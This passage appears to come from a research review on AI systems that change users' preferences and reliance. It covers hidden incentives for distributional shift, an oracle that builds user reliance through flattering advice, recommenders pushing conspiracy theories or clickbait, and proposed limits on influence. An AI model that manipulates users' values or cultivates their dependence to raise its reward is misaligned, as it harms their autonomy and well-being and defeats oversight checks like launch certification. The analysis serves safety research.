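Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already found, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), that training systems on immediate reward alone can fail to prevent the trouble attributed to long horizons. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. In their terms, an incentive to cause such a shift is present when doing so would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not come to pursue it more often than chance, however long it trained, and revealed if it would.

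One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains a whole point on the next step. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should never cooperate, because it gives no weight to later rewards. In another test, the learner predicts two random quantities that average zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next step, which lowers future error. In both tests, ordinary short-sighted learners almost always behaved as intended.

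The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop. They trained many copies of the learner in parallel and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still counted only its immediate reward, yet large populations often ended up cooperating. Copies that happened to cooperate collected points from their own earlier moves, so selection favoured them. This happened even when selection took place after every step. A Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop also went wrong in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so it credited cooperation with points that the previous move had earned.

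Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommendation. In their model, showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users shown articles that didn't interest them came back less often. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed more. When equally accurate recommenders were compared, the outer loop caused more change only above about 60 per cent accuracy, apparently because weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive. The drift was built into the simulation, so the result shows only that the outer loop increased it.

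The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited the next learner to arrive. This mostly removed the problem in the two tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

These experiments support Ammann's point about boundaries. A news company might run several recommenders that optimise only for the next click, and keep the ones whose readers are most active after six months. No individual recommender would plan ahead, but the company's choices would still favour whichever one had changed its readers most profitably.

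### When it pays to build reliance

The simulations show that a system can do better at its objective by influencing people, but not exactly when. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) derives a condition for when this happens with a system that can only give advice. AI safety researchers have long considered such a system, called an oracle, relatively safe because people are free to ignore it. But someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them once they have usually been right, and a year later she may follow every turn and be unable to work out the route herself.

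Let r be her reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. With probability r she does what the message recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to the messages m:

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,r_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1 - r_t)$$

The number η(m) measures how strongly a message m builds reliance, and it is high for flattering or engaging messages. The factor 1 − r is the room left for reliance to grow, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades.

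In each round the oracle either answers or cultivates. Answering gives the most useful reply and builds no reliance. Cultivating builds reliance at rate η, but makes the reply slightly less useful and lowers the user's approval by c points. The oracle's reward is the user's approval plus a bonus of αr. The bonus reflects Oberman's assumption that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher.

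Cultivating once is therefore an investment. It costs c now and raises reliance by η(1 − r), which adds αη(1 − r) to the next round's reward. The gain shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ in each later round as reliance fades, and by a further factor of γ through discounting. If the oracle only answers afterwards, the investment pays when the sum of these gains exceeds the cost:

$$\frac{\gamma\,\alpha\,\eta\,(1-r)}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} > c$$

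Setting r to 0, where there is most room to grow, and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

At or below this discount factor, always answering is the best policy. Above it, if reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches

$$\hat{r} = 1 - \frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\eta\gamma}$$

and to answer from then on. Oberman's main example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which puts the threshold at about 0.909. Starting from no reliance, the formulas give:

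| Discount factor | Best policy in a relationship without end | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Always answer | 0 |
| 0.95 | Cultivate for 64 rounds, then answer | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | Cultivate for 229 rounds, then answer | 0.90 |

All three rows use the same reward and differ only in how far ahead the oracle plans, so the length and memory of a deployment can matter as much as the objective.

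Now suppose the system's memory, and with it the user's reliance, returns to zero at the end of each session. A cultivating message in the first round lowers that round's reward by 0.1 and raises the reward of every later round in the session by 0.01. In a fifteen-round session, the fourteen later gains total 0.0973 at a discount factor of 0.95, so the oracle never cultivates. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.1020, which exceeds the 0.1 loss, so the oracle cultivates.

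This switch is abrupt, but its effect is small in the sixteen-round session. The best policy includes only one cultivating message, because too few rounds would remain for a second to be worthwhile, and that message raises reliance to 1 per cent. By the same calculation, the best policy for a fifty-round session would include 27 such messages and end with reliance at about 24 per cent.

### A check at launch, a cap and a reset

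Oberman measures the user's loss by the value she can guarantee herself whatever the oracle says, judged by what she wanted at the start. In the example, the user chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy task she values at 0. Without the oracle, she would always choose the hard task. If the oracle recommends the easy one, she follows that advice with probability r, so she can guarantee herself only 1 − r per round.

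Suppose a regulator certifies at launch that reliance is zero, and requires that no message shift a user's behaviour by more than her current reliance. Every message passes this test automatically, because if she follows advice 30 per cent of the time, no message can change what she does more than 30 per cent of the time. The permitted shift also grows with her reliance. A fixed limit per message would not help, since a flattering message can build reliance while recommending what she was already going to do. Oberman proves that for any certified starting level below 1, and any ceiling on the loss short of total loss, a sufficiently patient oracle will exceed the ceiling, so a certificate that ignores the horizon cannot guarantee that the loss stays below it.

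A cap on reliance, enforced from outside throughout the relationship, limits how much of her guarantee the user can lose. In the example, a cap of 0.2 means that she can always secure at least 0.8 per round. The general bound is much looser. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is informative only for caps below 0.05. A cap also leaves the oracle with a reason to cultivate reliance up to the limit, and it does not reverse harm already done. Oberman gives the example of a world with a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad one. If the oracle can push the user into the bad state with a probability of 5 per cent per round, the chance that she is there after 60 rounds is more than 95 per cent.

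A memory reset instead changes the incentive, because the best policy never includes cultivation if sessions are too short for it to be worthwhile. But a reset doesn't limit reliance within a session, which can be high if the user arrives trusting the system or comes to trust it quickly. If each message closed a fifth of the remaining gap to full reliance, reliance could reach 87 per cent by the last of ten rounds. Resets don't undo earlier harm. A cap also limits helpful advice, and a reset discards useful memory. Neither measure helps if the user's own skills fade through disuse.

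These results come from a deliberately simple model, in which the quality of the advice has no effect on reliance and users never use a message to form a different plan of their own. The results also depend on the assumed approval bonus, without which the oracle would never gain from cultivation. In the main example, the oracle gets as much approval for recommending the hard task as the easy one. Its reward gives it a reason to build reliance but no reason to misuse it, so the user loses her guarantee but not necessarily anything else.

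Oberman connects the model to performative prediction through the case where reliance does fade. If the oracle cultivates in every round, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), where growth and decay balance. With η at 0.01 and δ at 0.005, for instance, it settles at two thirds. Oberman identifies this balance point as performatively stable. It is a fixed point of the reliance equation, but it matches retraining only loosely. A model refitted to its current users would compare only this round's approval, and answering always earns c more approval than cultivating. The refitted model would therefore answer, and reliance would fade to zero. Only an oracle that plans ahead has a reason to stay at the balance point, which supports Carroll's objection to looking only one step ahead.

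The model covers how much of the advice a person follows, and Oberman leaves changes in what the person wants to future work. The calculation of the oracle's incentive would apply unchanged if her taste, rather than her reliance, followed the same equation and earned the same bonus, because the arithmetic does not depend on what r stands for. The results about her loss are harder to extend because they use her initial preferences as a fixed standard.

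## The case that changed values change the measure of success

Oberman measures a user's loss by what she wanted at the start. That standard is natural while the system changes only how much advice she follows. If the system also changes what she wants, somebody has to decide whether her starting preferences should remain the standard. A delivery firm never faces this decision because it counts its loss in hours of delay. When an AI system changes a person's values, it changes both the quantity it was uncertain about and the standard for judging the result. People who stress this point argue that a modeller could predict the change perfectly and still not know whether the system had done well.

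At the news assistant's stable point, for example, the feed has a share of 0.4. The average reader wanted 0.2 before exposure and wants 0.4 after it. The feed's squared error is 0 by her changed ideal and (0.4 − 0.2)², or 0.04, by her original one. For a feed of 0.2 these errors are reversed, so the two standards rank the feeds in opposite orders. More data would make the estimates of both ideals more accurate but would not determine which ideal to use.

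### One process, several reward functions

Carroll and colleagues state this problem formally with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A DR-MDP has a whole family of them:

$$M = \langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions. The person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods, and Θ is the set of cognitive states she could be in. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint probability of the next world state s′ and the person's next cognitive state θ′, given the current states and the action. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person in state θ assigns to a step from s to s′ under action a.

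Each R_θ applies to every step, including steps when the person is in a different state. She can therefore now give a low score to a future in which someone has manipulated her and she is happy about it.

A policy is optimal for θ if it has the highest expected total reward when every step is scored with R_θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach.

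In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to his usual views. With his usual views, Bob gives 10 to a step without the theories and −100 to a step with them. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 to a step with them and −100 to a step without. If Bob starts with his usual views, the totals over three steps are:

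| Preferences used to judge the steps | Never show the theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his usual views, for all three | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, for all three | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

The first two rows give different best policies, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. The third row gives a clear answer, but only because it is based on a prior choice about whose preferences count.

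### Adding the person to the state

A modeller who treats preferences as one more quantity that decisions change would include θ in the state and write a single reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′). Carroll and colleagues reply that this either assumes, without argument, which preferences to use in evaluating each step or leaves that choice open. The person starts each step in state θ and ends it in state θ′, and she may evaluate the step differently in each. If the modeller evaluates every step using θ, her preferences at that moment, as in the third row of the table, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the modeller doesn't specify which state to use, the model has no objective yet.

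They also prove that, once someone has chosen a rule for scoring a whole course of events, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that rule. The state records the entire history, and the system receives all its reward at the last step. So the planning view is right that standard methods can deal with changing preferences, but they apply only after someone has chosen the rule.

The mathematics may not be enough to make that choice. In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once the nudge has energised her, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's values are the same and change by the same rules. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the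 numbers must treat them alike.

One could object that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as Bob's coming to hold false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on such gaps. But they think it quite plausible that designers, who learn rewards from people's behaviour and answers, would arrive at similar rewards for cases that call for opposite treatment.

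A defender of the third row could also argue that if the numbers are right, Bob would be better off as a conspiracy theorist. This requires that his scores before and after the change use the same scale and that he doesn't exaggerate them. Over 100 steps, always showing the theories earns 9,800 by the third row's standard, and never showing them earns 1,000. If Bob knew this beforehand, he would have to rate the first step below −8,900, instead of −100, to prevent the change. The conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own score from 100 to 200 per step, which would make showing the theories score higher again. Both versions of Bob would therefore have a reason to keep exaggerating.

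### Five choices of whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Three depend on a baseline, such as how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. The other five differ in whose preferences they use and how many steps they count.

| Objective | Who judges each step | What the system does with Bob, if he starts with his usual views and has three or more steps ahead |
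|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Always shows the theories |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Always shows the theories |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Never shows them |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, with no later steps counted | Never shows them |
| Privileged reward | The person in one state that the designer chooses | Depends on the designer's choice |

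Real-time reward is appealing because the person who lives through a moment seems the best judge of it. Recommender systems that learn over many steps use something close to it when they add up clicks. But it can also favor changing people when the later gains outweigh the initial loss, which is the danger described in the planning view. With Bob, the system gets 110 less than it would by doing nothing on the first step, then 90 more on every later step, so its total is higher from the third step on.

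Final reward is based on the idea that people often understand an experience better afterwards. Companies use a similar standard when they train language models on human feedback, because raters compare answers after reading them. Final reward ignores every objection the person had before the change. Even with a single step, the best policy under this objective is to show Bob the theories, because he then rates that step at 100, while with his usual views he would have rated a step without them at only 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery from chatbots fits this pattern, since a model can raise its score by winning over the rater.

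If the system instead maximises the initial reward, it gains nothing directly by making the person easier to please. A developer does roughly this by learning a model of someone's preferences once and then training a system against it. One danger is that this locks in the person's initial preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, the system will keep showing him the theories, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back in. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because he will keep asking for the same thing.

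The initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it serves. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and gives every further step a score of −10. Maximizing the initial reward means making him a poet and keeping him one. Nothing limits how unhappy he could become, because the policy would be the same if the score were −1,000.

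With myopic reward, the system ignores all later steps, so it has no reason to try to change anyone's views for later gain. It doesn't try to influence Bob while he has his usual views. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, it shows him conspiracy theories from then on.

Privileged reward would solve the problem if the designer knew which of the person's states to trust. A common proposal is the state in which she would be calm, impartial and fully informed. Stigler and Becker's fixed utility would be another candidate if anyone could identify it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a real person into such an ideal state, or work out from her actual answers what she would say there. Trusting the wrong state also harms the person. If the designer trusts Derek's ambition, for example, the assistant makes him a poet and he is miserable.

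They conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic about designing acceptable systems, because people without a theory of whose wishes should count still manage to help friends and relatives who are changing.

### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove a condition under which influence is optimal for real-time reward over a long horizon. Their theorem covers a person with two possible cognitive states. She starts in the first, and one action, taken in one particular situation, moves her permanently to the second. The number of situations is finite and nothing happens by chance. Let r₁ be the highest average reward per step that the system can sustain without ever changing her, as she rates it in her first state. Let r₂ be the average reward per step that some policy sustains after the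 change, as she rates it in her second state. If r₂ is greater than r₁, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her.

As with Oberman's advice-giving oracle, changing her gives up reward now for higher reward later. If the change loses C in reward and each later step gains r₂ − r₁, the gains make up for the loss after about C/(r₂ − r₁) steps.

The condition compares ratings from two different states of mind, so r₂ can exceed r₁ just because she has become a more generous rater, even if her life hasn't gotten better.

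Short horizons also cause problems, because clickbait raises engagement now but makes people trust the recommender less later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives 5 points to an ordinary article and 8 to clickbait, and that after one piece of clickbait she gives only 2 points to anything. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait, for 8 points instead of 5. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait yields 26 points. Showing nine ordinary articles and then clickbait yields 53, the highest possible total, because her trust falls too late to lower any score. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

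A longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or gradually changing what she cares about. So a designer who changes the horizon may remove one kind of influence and encourage another.

### Layers of preference and changes that may be noise

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that preferences belong in the state, but object that the DR-MDP leaves out their layers, which are short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A reader may crave scandal, for example, but also value being well informed. If these layers conflict, it is unclear which one a single reward function should represent.

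They also argue that people partly construct their preferences while acting and answering questions. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. If wording affects the answer, methods that narrow a value set by asking questions may slightly change the preferences they treat as fixed.

In Kanwal and Tran's model, a system estimates the person's true well-being over the whole course of events and tries to increase it, within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns inner coherence. D measures how strongly her layers disagree about what to do at each step, and its total over time, with later steps discounted if appropriate, must stay below a set level. The system could meet this limit by helping the reader follow the news she values, or by wearing down that value until she cared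 only about scandal. The model has other limits, including one against manipulation, which should rule out some such cases.

Their target, true well-being, is harder to accept because they define it to include the satisfaction of the person's preferences, and somebody still has to decide which preferences, from which time, to count. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true reward function. Limits on how a system may change someone could be useful without such a function, but the model needs one to define what the system should maximise.

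Some apparent changes in values may not be real changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences can be unstable over time and asks which of them an AI system should follow. If later answers reflect better-formed preferences, they deserve attention, and the paper suggests reweighting the data. If answers vary at random, it suggests training methods that tolerate noise. As with Bob and Diana, the designer has to know why an answer changed, and the answer alone doesn't reveal that.

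### Adapted, past and future desires

Philosophers discussed these questions long before recommender systems existed. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) starts from the fable of a starving fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are unripe. If the aim is to satisfy wants, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive, and asks why satisfying them should be the test of a good social choice.

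According to the preface to the reissue, Elster adds that if people adapted without limit, any action would satisfy their desires, so the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance. If news readers came to want whatever share of scandal they saw, every feed would be a stable point, and the average reader would be equally content with no scandal or only scandal.

Contentment is weak evidence that things went well for either the fox, who adapts to what he can't have, or the reader, who adapts to what she gets. Not every adapted preference is suspect, though. An injured dancer who gives up the stage and comes to love teaching may be much better off for having adapted.

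Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. He writes that most people believe any future person must be either them or someone else. He compares this with the belief that a creature either is or isn't a person, though many now regard personhood as a matter of degree. If identity over time also came in degrees, a later self with very different values might have less claim on someone's present choices, and an earlier self might have less claim on her later choices. Changing a person profoundly to make her content would then look more like harming one person to please another.

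In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew collects cases that test such claims. In one, which he relates to Parfit's poet, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If past desires count for nothing, she should accept the university's offer. If they count as much as present ones, her years of longing might oblige her to join a band she no longer cares about.

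Future desires raise the opposite difficulty. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, a decision he can't reverse. He knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money instead. Serving his present values would frustrate his wishes in retirement, but serving his future values would mean giving up a generous plan because he expects to become less generous to strangers.

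Knowing that someone will be glad afterwards doesn't settle such cases either. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other. Her later preference is sincere and predictable, yet it seems a poor reason not to wait. It would be decisive under an objective that used only her final preferences.

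The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. With Sunstein, she applies this idea to nudges, which steer people's choices. One way to test a nudge is to ask whether the person approves of it afterwards. According to Pettigrew's paper on nudging, Paul and Sunstein object that the person may approve only because the nudge changed their values. The same objection applies to a news company that points to its readers' high ratings.

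In some cases no choice would satisfy the person who results from it. Suppose Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, and she will wish she had. In performative prediction terms, neither choice is stable.

### Weighing one's selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person should make such decisions as if she were a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves. For beliefs, she can rely on those she has now, since rational beliefs already take account of what she knows about her other selves. Her values do not combine in this way, so she takes a weighted average:

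$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P_a(s) \sum_{i} \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a)$$

Here a is an action, and s is one way the world might go, including how her values would develop. P_a(s) is the probability she now gives to s if she does a, and U_{s,i}(a) is how much her self at time i would value the outcome of a in s. The weights α_{s,i} lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each s. She should choose the action with the highest V.

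With fixed weights, this does restore a fixed objective. Let x be the share of sensational items in the news feed. Give the average reader's original ideal of 0.2 a weight of α, and give the remaining weight to the ideal she forms after exposure, 0.2 + 0.5x. The combined loss is

$$\alpha\,(x - 0.2)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(0.5x - 0.2)^2$$

and the share that minimises it is

$$x = \frac{0.4\,(1+\alpha)}{1+3\alpha}$$

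| Weight on her original ideal | Best share | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.0040 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.0028 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Equal weights lead to a feed much closer to her original ideal. Her changed ideal partly follows the feed, so lowering the share moves it away from that ideal more slowly than raising it moves it away from her original one. The designer can find this feed in a single calculation, as in decision-dependent robust optimisation, but ordinary retraining would not stay there, because readers shown a share of 0.24 would come to want 0.32, and the share would climb back towards 0.4.

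This calculation assumes that both selves measure their losses on the same scale. Pettigrew acknowledges that some philosophers deny that we can compare different selves' utilities this way, and he discusses several methods of doing it. He also considers Paul's objection that people may not know what utilities their future selves would have.

Another objection is that the result may depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew's manuscript illustrates this with an example that doesn't quite work, about adopting a child called Sophie. By his calculation, not adopting scores 1, while adopting scores 2 if "becoming Sophie's parent" is a single outcome but 0 if he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one. The calculation that gives 0 treats the two temperaments as equally likely even in futures where he has become certain of one. With consistent probabilities,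 adopting scores 2 either way. He also gives a general argument that coarse and fine descriptions can give different results, and his reply is to use a description detailed enough to include everything any of the person's selves would care about. The designer of an AI system would then have to foresee everything a user might come to value.

The larger difficulty is that a system can influence the weights. The formula indexes them by s as well as i, so they can depend on how events go, which the system's actions affect. If the system never shows Bob the conspiracy theories, all his selves have his usual views and the result is 10 per step. If it always shows them, only his first self has his usual views, and the later selves approve because the system has changed their views. With a weight of w on the first self, the result is −100w + 100(1 − w) per step, which exceeds 10 whenever w is below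 0.45. If all his selves have equal weight, always showing the theories therefore scores higher once there are at least three steps.

The designer could prevent this by giving Bob's first self a fixed weight of more than 0.45. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, no choice of weight would help him stop being one, because continuing to show him the theories would score 100 per step and stopping would score at most 10.

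Asking the person to set the weights doesn't remove the problem, because her answer depends on her present state of mind, which the system can change. Suppose the news reader at first gives her original ideal half the weight. The combined loss falls below its starting value of 0.0040 if that weight drops below a fifth or rises above a half, and it reaches zero if either self gets all the weight. An assistant that could influence her answer would therefore achieve a lower loss by leading her to give all the weight to one self, no matter which. The designer could prevent this by fixing the weights in advance, but that means deciding for her how much each self should count.

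*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Pettigrew's idea to personal AI assistants. It points out that an assistant which learns only from a user's past preferences gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. It proposes updating the assistant's model of her values quickly, which may partly prevent lock-in. Quick updates shift weight from her older selves to more recent ones, but still give none to her future selves. For the news assistant, they would only bring the feed to 0.4 sooner.

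Pettigrew designed his rule for a person who chooses on behalf of her own selves. Someone who adopts a child may expect to change and accept that as part of the decision. A reader whose taste drifts never made such a decision, and the company that chose the feed may profit from the drift. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that outside forces can change people's values, and that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for theories of autonomy. His rule would give the same weighted average for two readers with the same sequence of selves and the same weights, even if one sought out the change and the other never noticed it.

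## The case for limiting influence against a baseline

Pettigrew's weights still require someone to decide how much each of a person's selves should count. Some researchers try to avoid that decision by limiting the system's influence, which they measure against how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. If designers can keep influence small, or allow only influence that nobody could object to, they may not have to say which preferences are right.

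*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) argues for this approach when part of the world is "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. It may be wrong for a company to rank its users' beliefs at all, and a company that tried might rank them badly. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove the system's incentive to control beliefs than give it an incentive to produce the right ones.

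Carroll and colleagues define influence with an inaction policy, π₀, which does nothing at every step. A policy π influences a person if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_0)$$

Here θ_t is her cognitive state at step t and H is the horizon. Any difference counts as influence, whether or not it harms her. A policy also influences her if it stops her from changing her mind when she otherwise would have.

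### Scoring by the preferences she would have had

One proposal changes only how the designer scores the system. The designer forecasts what the person would want at each step if the system did nothing, and then judges the system's actions by those preferences:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts reward. The system cannot raise its score by making her easier to please, because the score ignores any taste she acquires from the system. The reward also avoids locking in her initial preferences, since the forecast includes changes that she would have undergone anyway.

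If inaction for the news assistant means a feed with no sensational items, the average reader's ideal share of such items is 0.2. Showing a share of x raises that ideal to 0.2 + 0.5x. The natural shifts reward is highest at a share of 0.2. At that share the reader still comes to want 0.3, but this shift doesn't increase the assistant's reward.

In their earlier work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues imagined a user who can see all the available content and fully controls how her preferences develop. Nobody can observe such a user, so they approximated the natural course of her preferences by simulating random recommendations. They then trained a long-horizon recommender on the sum of three scores, which used the user's current preferences, her initial ones and those she would have had with random recommendations. This recommender scored 5.28 by current preferences, lower than one trained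 on long-run engagement alone, but its other two scores were 6.21 and 4.57, compared with scores below zero for the engagement-trained recommender. A higher total is unsurprising because the training rewarded all three scores. The drop in long-run engagement, about 30 per cent in this simulation, is the useful finding.

In his comment on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Carroll says that natural shifts can at least guarantee that a system's effect is not arbitrarily bad. That guarantee is based on the preferences a user would have had without the system, so it may not help the user whose preferences the system has changed. In the clickbait example, the reader loses trust after the first piece. If she would have stayed trusting without the system, the natural shifts reward is 8 points for each piece of clickbait, or 80 for ten, and the system shows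 her nothing else. The actual reader values the ten pieces at only 26 points in total. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues lists clickbait, along with Derek the reluctant poet, among the cases where the natural shifts objective still leads to undesirable influence.

### Restricting which policies the system may use

A stricter version requires each course the person's preferences might take to be as likely as it would be under inaction. The system picks the policy with the highest real-time reward among those that meet this condition. For the news assistant, any sensational item would move the reader's ideal, so the feed has to stay empty even though she wants a share of 0.2. Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

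They also propose allowing influence if every version of the person would accept it. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when she judges every step in state θ. Inaction always passes this test. To avoid settling for it unnecessarily, the designer discards any policy that passes if another passing policy is at least as good for every θ and better for some θ.

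This rule gives the news assistant more room than one might expect. The reader's reachable ideals range from 0.2, with an empty feed, to 0.7, with only sensational items. Judged by an ideal of 0.2, a share of 0.4 is just as good as an empty feed, and anything higher is worse. The limit is higher for higher ideals, so every share up to 0.4 passes. The second step removes shares below 0.2, because 0.2 is better by every reachable ideal. The remaining shares, from 0.2 to 0.4, include the stable point at which readers want twice as much scandal as they did at first.

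In Bob's case, however, the only acceptable policy is never to show him conspiracy theories, because with his usual views he objects to every step on which the system does so. Diana's rewards have the same structure, so her trainer may never nudge her to exercise.

### Removing the path through the person

Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams, where arrows show what affects what. They call a system's reason to control something an instrumental control incentive. In a given diagram, such an incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. For the news assistant, one such chain runs from the feed, through the reader's taste, to her later clicks.

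Their path-specific objective removes this chain from the calculation while leaving it in the world. The designer first decides which part of the world is delicate, and picks a default action ā. The next step is to forecast Z_ā, the course the delicate part would take after the default action. The designer then scores each possible action a by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

where U is the total reward. Everything else responds to a, but the delicate part behaves as if the system had chosen ā.

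In the first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay where they are whatever it does, so it treats the short path as blocked and takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

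That flexibility is a problem when the system itself caused the change, even unintentionally. Suppose the news assistant treats the reader's current ideal as fixed each time it chooses a feed. The feed then follows the same path as under ordinary retraining and approaches 0.4, although the assistant never gains from shifting her ideal. Always using her original ideal would hold the feed at 0.2, but would also ignore any change of mind she had for other reasons.

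Farquhar and colleagues recognise that removing the incentive to change the delicate part is enough only if that part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since these preferences already withstand pressure from many sides.

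Their second test shows what happens without stability. They took the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in whatever they see, and applied the path-specific objective to the outer loop that selects the best recommenders. This slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and accuracy stayed about the same. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy of rotating recommenders between environments looked better at first but eventually led to more drift. It made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics.

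Estimating the objective is also difficult. It combines the taste a reader would have after one feed with the clicks and other outcomes of a different feed, and no experiment can produce both in the same reader. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify this quantity beyond the effects of a single step. A designer can compute it in a simulator, but must then trust the simulator's model of how people change.

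### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would permit some influence and limit its size. They measure the distance d between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy π₀, which need not be inaction:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t}\Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{for every } t$$

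B is a budget for the whole period, and δ_max is a cap at each step.

Suppose the cap for the news assistant is 0.05 and the baseline is again an empty feed. The reader's ideal moves by 0.5x, so the share x cannot exceed 0.1. At that limit, she wants a share of 0.25 but gets 0.1.

She would be better off with a share of 0.2 by either her original ideal or the one she acquires. By her original ideal, the capped feed is 0.1 too low, while a feed of 0.2 is exactly right. By the ideal she acquires from each feed, the capped feed is 0.15 too low, while a feed of 0.2, after which she would want 0.3, is only 0.1 too low. Someone who favours the cap can reply that a real designer knows neither ideal precisely, and that a small shift limits the damage from errors in both. In this case, though, that protection leaves her with a dull feed.

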